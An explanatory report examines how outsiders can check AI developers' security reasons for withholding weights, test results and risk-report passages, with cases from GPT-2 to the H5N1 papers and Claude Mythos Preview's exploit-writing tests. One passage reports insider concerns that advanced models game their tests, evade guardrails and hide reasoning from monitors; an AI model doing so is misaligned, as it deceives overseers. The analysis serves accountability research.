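# Independent verification of security reasons for withholding details of AI models

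## What AI developers withhold and why outsiders cannot easily check the reasons

AI companies publish much about their models but withhold more. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They largely decide for themselves what to disclose about how they trained a model, what it can do and how it behaved in safety tests. When they withhold something, they often cite security.

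A security justification is a developer's claim that it is withholding information because disclosure would help someone cause serious harm. Some of these justifications are clearly good, such as the one for not publishing a method for getting a chatbot to help with a nerve agent. But customers, researchers, investors and legislators have to decide how far to believe each justification, and the developer is usually withholding the evidence that would settle the question.

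### What developers withhold, and from whom

The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that a neural network learns in training, because anyone who has them has the model. Some companies, including DeepSeek and IBM, publish their weights. Most frontier developers instead keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that API access was the most common form of release among the notable models of 2025 and that few developers shared their training code.

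Developers can name some way that disclosing nearly any kind of detail might help an attacker. They usually also have something else to gain by withholding it.

| What developers withhold | Possible security reason | Other reasons for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone could run the model and strip out its safeguards | Competitors would get the product for nothing |
| Architecture (the design of the network) and training methods | Others could build an equally dangerous model sooner | Competitors could copy the design |
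| Training data | The data may include hazardous material, or show where to plant false material | Copyright holders could sue |
| Training compute (the amount of calculation used) | Hostile states would learn what a comparable model costs | Competitors would learn it too |
| Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities | Attackers would learn what the model is good for | Bad results could deter customers or invite regulation |
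| Details of safeguards | Attackers would know what to evade | Weak safeguards would embarrass the company |
| Transcripts of tests | They may contain working instructions for an attack | They may show the model misbehaving |
| The existence of unreleased models | Thieves would know what to look for | Competitors would learn the company's plans |

The reasons in the middle column vary widely in strength. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over the model. It is much harder to see how anyone could use a single figure for training compute to cause harm.

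How much a developer withholds also depends on the audience. The public mostly gets documents. Developers release a system card with a new model, reporting its capabilities and the results of safety tests. A risk report is an argument, with evidence, about how likely the developer's models are to cause catastrophic harm. It can cover models that a company runs only internally, as *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* points out. Developers may redact specific passages from risk reports before publishing them.

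External evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, can see more. They include the non-profit METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's April 2026 policy promises outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, and that developers who give more access do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

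### Why the reason is hard to check

Suppose a developer redacts a page of a risk report and explains that the page describes a way past the filter that stops its model from helping with nerve agents. If the explanation is true, publishing the page to prove it would reveal the method, so an honest developer keeps the page redacted. A developer hiding an embarrassing test result could give the same explanation, and outside readers cannot tell the two cases apart.

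The difficulty of checking developers' reasons for secrecy matters more because secrecy mostly benefits them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests two explanations for what companies leave out: copyright suits give them a reason to say little about training data, and publishing what they know about risks could expose them to claims from customers whom those risks later harm. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes the growth of secrecy about data to competition and the wish to avoid liability, and does not list security as a cause. Developers also have investors to consider. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how, in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both balancing preparations to sell shares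 to the public with assurances to governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk.

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) notes that companies commonly defend limits on outside access by citing privacy and security together with trade secrets (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect). These limits also make it easier for a developer under competitive pressure to overstate how well its system works.

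Any particular justification may still be true, because a company can have sincere commercial and security reasons for withholding the same details. But since the company gains from withholding them, its word alone should carry less weight than the word of someone with nothing to gain. Full publication is not the remedy. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but they accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. They propose that independent experts examine those details in private and publish their conclusions.

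### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The practice can be traced fairly clearly to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. The model could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a much smaller version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November 2019.

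By then OpenAI had been looking for misuse for nine months. It reported finding no strong evidence of any, only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, and added that it could not be aware of every threat. GPT-2 is one of the few cases in which a developer released what it had withheld and told the public whether it had found the misuse it feared. The result is still hard to interpret. The danger may have been slight from the start, the slow release may have given others time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unseen. But the release did allow outsiders to test the full model for themselves.

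With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI went further and withheld a description of the model as well as its weights. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, and cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Because OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list at once, readers could not tell which items it was withholding for safety and which for business, or whether it would have published any of them without competitors. OpenAI also said in the report that it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This plan was a rudimentary form of independent review, though OpenAI would pick the advisers and could ignore their advice.

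### Models the public cannot use

In 2023 the argument was about the details of a model that anyone could try, but by late 2026 it had extended to models that outsiders cannot use at all. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubt whether their companies' strongest models are fit for public release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of the report, describes those models as far more capable than the ones on sale. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources worried mainly that training by reward can teach advanced models to game their tests and get round their guardrails, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning, sometimes behind explanations made to satisfy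 the people monitoring them.

The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot test a model that only employees can use. There is good public evidence of the models' strength, though, which outsiders can confirm more easily than the danger. Daily Sabah, citing Axios, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model, and that OpenAI has used its own unreleased model in proving results on hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, but they cannot check a report that a model misled its monitors, because the evidence is in test transcripts that the companies hold.

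Developers also keep models internal for reasons other than security. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic mentioned an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which the company had no plans to release. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Earlier that year, it had held back Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, although Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) noted that it had never formally planned a general release of that version. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company withheld a model because it was dangerous or because it never intended to make it a product.

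### How much outsiders can check

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled since 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the longest-running measure of what developers disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, such as data and compute, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic. Two people separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

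xAI announced that it trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records that the company received no credit for this, because the indicator requires an actual quantity, though one significant figure is enough.

The average came to about 41 out of 100, against 58 the year before. It fell partly because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, compute and other resources. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published enough for someone else to rerun its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether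 a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, is limited evidence of what a frontier developer could safely publish, because IBM's model was nowhere near the frontier and, by IBM's account, cost about $10 million. Anthropic and Google offer a better comparison. Wan and colleagues say both companies justified withholding some information on security grounds. Yet both earned the point for disclosing how they protect their model weights from theft, which must be among the most security-sensitive questions in the index. They evidently saw no danger in answering at the level of detail the index requires.

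A company earns its points for disclosing something, whether or not anyone can confirm it. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether readers can confirm what developers claim. It used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each of 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from the information released alongside it. The claims came from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. The sample is small, and another rubric would change which claims count as verifiable.

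A larger count found a similar but less severe problem. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from model cards (short descriptions that developers post with a model) and from reports of HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Overall, 38% of the claims were well supported, but only 26% of the safety claims were. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term "evidential inversion" for this pattern, in which more consequential claims come with less material for checking them. For example, when a developer writes that expert testers found that a model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or explains where it set the threshold for "dangerous".

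Secrecy accounts for only some of this. The most common faults Chaudhury found were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and missing access to the setting in which the developer ran it. A developer may have a sound security reason for withholding access, and occasionally for describing the procedure incompletely, if it includes questions about pathogens. It has no security reason to write ambiguously or to withhold the number of times it ran a test.

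## The parts of a security justification and how to test each one

When a developer withholds a detail for security reasons, it is making five claims at once:

1. Some identifiable actor, such as a criminal group or a hostile state, could use the detail to do harm.
2. The detail would add to what that actor already has.
3. The added harm would be serious.
4. The harm outweighs what defenders, researchers and the public lose by not seeing the detail.
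5. Nothing narrower would do, such as withholding fewer words, for a shorter time or from fewer people.

The justification needs all five parts. Even if terrorists would want a page of a developer's risk report, the developer may have no good reason to withhold it. A textbook might contain the same instructions, or deleting two sentences might make the page harmless.

### The claims as an inequality

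Everything except the question of narrower withholding fits into one line:

(p₁ − p₀) × H > B

Here p₁ is the probability that someone causes the harm if the developer publishes the detail, and p₀ is the probability if it does not. H is the size of the harm. B is the benefit of disclosure, including any attacks that defenders would prevent with the information. When the left side is larger, the developer should not publish the detail in full. A developer that explains only how terrible a nerve agent attack would be has argued for a large H but has not shown that secrecy makes an attack less likely.

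In the earlier example of the redacted page on how to get past a model's nerve agent filter, suppose an attack would do 10 billion dollars of harm, including a dollar value for deaths. Suppose also that the probability of an attack over the next year is 1 in 10,000 if the method stays secret and 3 in 10,000 if the developer publishes it. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

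| What the developer publishes | Added probability of an attack | Expected added harm (dollars) | Benefit of disclosure (dollars) | Net effect (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method that nobody else knows | 2 in 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 | −1,500,000 |
| A method already on a public forum | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | +200,000 |
| Only a summary of the secret method | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 400,000 | +390,000 |

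The answer reverses when the method is already public. Nerve agents are just as dangerous in that case, but publication adds much less to the probability of harm. It helps attackers only slightly, by confirming that the method works. The benefit of publication shrinks less, because readers still learn that the developer knew of the problem.

The best choice for the secret method is a summary, in which the developer could report that testers got past the filter, how often they succeeded and whether it has fixed the fault. So even when publishing a full page would do more harm than good, a developer can be wrong to withhold all of it.

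Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but a reviewer may only need to judge whether the added probability is above or below 1 in 20,000, where the two sides are equal for these values of harm and benefit. The inequality is easier to abuse when the possible harm is very large. Someone who sets H at millions of deaths can justify withholding almost anything with a tiny added probability, so a reviewer should ask for separate evidence that p₁ and p₀ differ at all.

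### Who holds the evidence

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor could use the detail | Known groups with the motive, skill and materials | Use requires rare skills or equipment | Police and intelligence agencies; developers, in their records of misuse |
| It adds to what the actor has | Skilled people fail to get the same result from public sources and other models | The detail is in papers, on forums or in a freely available model | Mostly the public; governments for classified material |
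| The added harm is serious | Past attacks, expert estimates | Working countermeasures exist | Specialists and governments |
| The harm outweighs the loss | No defence exists, or defenders already know | Defenders could fix the problem; customers would decide differently | Defenders, researchers and customers |
| Nothing narrower would do | Experts can reconstruct the detail from a partial version | A shorter redaction removes the danger | The developer, which has the full text |

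Only some parts of this table depend on evidence that the developer alone holds. Outsiders can often investigate whether a detail is already public without seeing it, provided the developer describes what kind of detail it withheld. For example, if the developer says it withheld a way of getting synthesis instructions out of a chatbot, they can search for published methods. A note that the developer removed "security-sensitive material" is too vague to investigate.

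Writers on AI misuse often don't ask how much risk publishing a detail would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which concerns models with public weights, calls this marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what existing technology already poses. It assesses marginal risk in six steps: naming the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, giving evidence of the marginal risk, asking how easily new defences could follow, and stating the uncertainties. The paper rated seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found that four gave no evidence of marginal risk. Their conclusions could still be right, but they are unsupported on that point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

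The comparison also goes out of date as better models become available to everyone. A secret that added a lot in January may add almost nothing by December, so a developer should date its justification and review it.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) presents a way to weigh how much published research helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The paper followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security. Researchers in that field usually publish software flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

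Attackers gain little from knowledge that they would have acquired anyway or that they cannot apply. Those who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into the zone depends on what a researcher publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps strong groups, ready-made code helps weaker ones, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. Even if a hostile state could work out a detail for itself, less capable attackers may not be able to, so the state's ability is a poor argument for publication.

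Defenders gain from disclosure when they did not already know of the problem, an effective fix exists and the fix can spread easily. Software is often easy to fix, since its maker can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Disclosing nuclear technology helps attackers far more than defenders, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

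Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the locks, because it exploits social habits that nobody can patch. For instance, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than with software flaws.

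This conclusion applies only partly to the details that developers withhold today. The paper is about research that others can build on, and it deliberately leaves out benefits other than security, such as holding laboratories to account. A fault in a chatbot's filter is closer to a software flaw, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change the filter for every user at once, though it may not be able to fix the fault completely.

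Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publishing is harmless because someone else will soon publish the same material, or because it adds only a little to the existing literature. They would ask which rule the whole field should follow. If every laboratory considered only its own small addition, the additions could add up to a complete method. This is a good objection to judging each publication only by its own marginal risk, but it doesn't apply once the complete detail is public, because no rule can make it secret again.

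### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Cryptographers start from a presumption against secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies capture equipment and bribe staff, so the design will eventually leak, and an army can change a key much more easily than a whole system. Open designs also let outsiders find weaknesses the designers missed.

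The principle counts against a developer whose safeguard would fail if people knew how it worked. Users will learn much about it by trial and error anyway.

A cipher can be public because only a small, replaceable key has to stay secret. A chatbot's filter has no such key, and an attacker with a copy of the filter can search for its errors in private. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news, along with a detector for it. Grover articles that had already passed the detector's screening were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. This was a reason not to release the detector freely.

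Kerckhoffs was writing about defences, so his principle gives no guidance on whether to publish a recipe for a nerve agent. Keeping some of a safeguard's design secret is reasonable as an extra layer of protection, but a reviewer should ask how well the safeguard works against testers who know its design.

### Applying the test to different details

An unpatched software flaw easily passes the test, but usually only until a patch is released. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies urged everyone to move to newer standards without these weaknesses, but withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to Hindustan Times'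 *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, while the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The case for withholding the methods is strong. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the cryptography has to be replaced, and the companies don't expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. They gave defenders most of what they need by announcing the problem and the remedy. Still, if two companies found weaknesses separately, others probably can too, so secrecy may only delay attackers. The timelines seem less useful to an attacker, though they might show how much effort the search took. The statement gives no separate reason for withholding them.

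Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so the expected harm from publishing was small. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that the HAWK attack is easier to check. Anyone can run its code and see within hours whether it works against a weaker version of the scheme, but the AES result is a subtle speedup that needs expert scrutiny. A reviewer working in private would also find the AES result harder to check.

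The security case for withholding a safeguard's design is stronger for some details than for others. Knowing the exact filter and the threshold at which it blocks an answer could help an attacker evade it. An attacker would learn much less from knowing that a filter exists and how often it fails, and customers need to know both. Developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), because a good safeguard can make a model easier to release, so competitors would want the design.

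Test questions can be hazardous if they concern pathogens or cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues give another good reason for keeping questions private, which is to keep them out of training data. This reason is unrelated to misuse, so it applies to harmless questions too. Neither reason justifies withholding everything about a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to publish the number and type of questions, the scoring method and one example with the model's response. Where even this would be dangerous, it recommends giving the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and printing the third party's statement in the report.

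Preventing criminal misuse is rarely a good reason to withhold a training method, because few criminals could afford to train a frontier model with it. Rival companies and some states could use it, however. Bucknall and colleagues list only commercial incentives for withholding architecture and training methods. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret method soon loses much of its value, so a delay in publishing could replace permanent secrecy.

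A summary safety score is the hardest detail to justify withholding. Attackers might use it to choose which model to try, but they can usually learn the same thing by using the product. Without the score, the public often lacks the main evidence for the developer's claim that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report average or maximum scores, the uncertainty and the number of test runs, even for biological weapons tests.

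### Misuse, racing and commercial value

Developers often merge three reasons for secrecy. They may want to keep a detail from people who would use it to do harm. They may want to avoid speeding up rival developers, who could then build equally dangerous models with less time for safety work. Or they may want to protect the commercial value of what they know.

The five-part test works best for misuse. If the worry is that disclosure would speed up an AI race, the actor is a rival that could certainly use the detail, and the size of the harm depends on how dangerous faster progress is, which is disputed. A developer that cites only commercial harm has not given a security justification, because the loss falls on the company and its investors, though the law may protect the information as a trade secret.

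Racing and commercial reasons are hard to tell apart because almost any detail that speeds up a rival also shrinks the developer's lead. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish giving both reasons for the company's redactions to a METR report in November 2026.

A reviewer can look for cases where fear of a race and commercial interest would lead to different behaviour. A developer that fears a race should be willing to publish safety methods that do not make models more capable, even if they help a competitor's sales. It should also refuse to license a powerful training method to another developer at any price, and stop withholding the method once its rivals have it. These tests are not conclusive, but a developer that does the reverse is probably protecting its business. Developers could make the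 reviewer's work much easier by marking each redaction with its reason and saying whether they would make the redaction for that reason alone.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A US advisory board considered most of these questions when it reviewed two scientific papers. Separate teams led by Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

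In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to assess how people might misuse the results, weigh the risks and benefits of publishing them, and recommend whether and how to publish. The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes.

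The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an explanation reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members said they feared that someone could use the details to start a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918, and thought the basic result was enough to warn the world. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier countered that terrorists had much easier and probably more effective options than modifying bird flu.

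The redaction could work only if flu researchers and health officials had a private way to get the missing details. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants, who read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that nobody could set up such a channel quickly enough. Some added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group also agreed that the mutation data would help health authorities watch for dangerous strains in the wild.

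The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, since the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One author had clarified that the airborne virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the windpipe or nose. The majority also had new evidence that the data would help surveillance, and worried that redaction would damage international cooperation.

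One member, Ken Berns, explained more bluntly in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board had found redaction could not work, because no good international system existed for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. Both accounts are probably true. The revised papers looked less dangerous, and withholding only the details had proved impractical. Both papers were eventually published.

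The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript as the rest of the board and concluded that it would directly enable misuse. The members disagreed even though they had full access, a classified briefing and the chance to question the authors. They did at least hear a strong case for disclosure from people who knew the details, because the scientists wanted to publish. When an AI developer withholds something, the people who know the details usually work for the company that wants it kept secret.

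Later that year, the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) listed four features that might justify restricting a bird flu paper: the research creates a virus that could substantially harm populations, the danger is near-term, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little further information or skill. The board's checklist weighs harms against benefits, except in very rare cases where no benefit could outweigh the risk. For other cases, it offers ways to withhold less, by cutting the content, delaying publication or limiting distribution. But the board acknowledged that there was still no system for giving sensitive findings only to selected people who needed them, so in practice the choice was between publishing openly and severely restricting access, for example by classifying the work.

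## Checking claims about dangerous capabilities while the model stays closed

When a developer says a model is too dangerous to release, outsiders need to know whether the model can do what the developer says, and whether it can do much more than the tools attackers already have. They can find out in four main ways while the weights stay secret.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Where it fails |
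|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by a government institute | Access to the model and the institute's own tests | How the model compares with others on the same tasks | Test targets may be easier than real ones, and the government may not publish the results |
| Reports from partners | Access to the model and the partner's own software | How well the model works on real systems | The developer chooses the partners, who rarely run a controlled comparison |
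| Reproduction with public models | The developer's published examples | Whether attackers could already do the same | A flaw is much easier to find when the tester knows where it is |
| Later confirmation | Patches, disclosures or a release of the model | Whether specific claims were true | It comes months later, and the released model may have the dangerous ability blocked |

Outsiders have used all four on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to only about 50 organisations when it announced the model in April 2026.

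### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos because the model was so good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Through Project Glasswing, it gave companies such as Microsoft and Apple access to the model so they could fix their software before similar models became widely available.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They asked Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since patched, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. In a test on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take full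 control of any. Mythos also found flaws that nobody had reported. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash computers running it. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD gave an attacker complete control of some servers running that system.

Carlini and colleagues withheld most of the other flaws because more than 99% were still unpatched, and they conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published codes tied to the exact text of the secret reports, so that readers can later confirm that Anthropic did not change the reports.

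Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues explained two of the exploits in detail. Patches had been available for over a year, so experts can check those two exploits at little risk. This is a good way to demonstrate a dangerous ability safely, although the two examples are the ones Anthropic thought showed the model at its best.

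### What the evidence left out

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports flaws that are not real). She also said that by refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation, the company improved its "safety first" image and made it harder for experts to validate its claims. Henry Ajder thought the claims were substantial and did not see the announcement as security theatre.

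Without the comparison, readers cannot judge how much risk the model adds. They also need the false-positive rate, because a tool that flagged every line of code would catch every flaw but be useless. Anthropic had no obvious security reason to leave out either figure, since an attacker could not use them to locate a flaw.

In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but called its evidence a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had. Schneier and Lie thought this impressive but incomplete without the rate of false alarms. They called for independent audits, compulsory disclosure of overall performance figures and funded access for researchers.

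According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, published six weeks after the announcement, Mythos had reported 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

This answers much, but not all, of the objection about false positives. In the procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe, another copy of Mythos screens the findings before any human sees them, so the false-positive rate for the raw output is probably higher. The larger sample also shows much less agreement on severity than the 198 reports did. And a false-positive rate does not show how many flaws the model missed.

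Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, measured false alarms and misses for one type of flaw. In its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, 80% of Mythos's reports were correct, but it found only 13.9% of the known flaws. A model with public weights did better on both measures for $4.29 a run. Semgrep acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored Mythos's answers with a language model but the others with fixed rules.

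### Tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tasks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

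AISI's test results are the best independent evidence that Mythos was a real advance, because AISI designed the tests itself and has no product to sell. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI also tested a somewhat different skill from the one that most worried Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks as a main reason for the limited release. A model that can take over a weak network may still be unable to write an exploit for well-protected software such as Firefox.

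A test result also applies only to the version the institute received. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished the network attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but anyone relying on the first test would probably have underrated the newer version.

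The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also has extensive access to closed models, but the public sees little of what it finds. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators could see what the models can do when safeguards don't block their answers.

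In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models internally and still published some work on Chinese models, including NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July. But NIST's online publication list shows no 2026 assessment of Mythos or any other American model.

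The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and that its staff answered to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

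The US government's rules for deciding which models companies may release are secret too. A records request produced 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

Officials can act on an unpublished test, so it may still protect the public. But it does not help customers or researchers judge the developer's claim, because they would have to trust the government as well as the company. Developers can publish some of an institute's findings themselves. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Anthropic's system card for later versions of Mythos lists several weaknesses that AISI found, and none from CAISI.

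### Reports from partners with access

Partners can test a model on real software they know well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. These reports deserve some weight, because a company that must repair its own software has little reason to invent flaws in it.

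The partners' reports are still weak evidence of how much better Mythos is than other models. Anthropic chose the partners and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. A team that gets a powerful new tool and a deadline may also search harder than before. Cloudflare called Mythos "a real step forward" but found it hard to compare cleanly with earlier models because it does a different kind of work.

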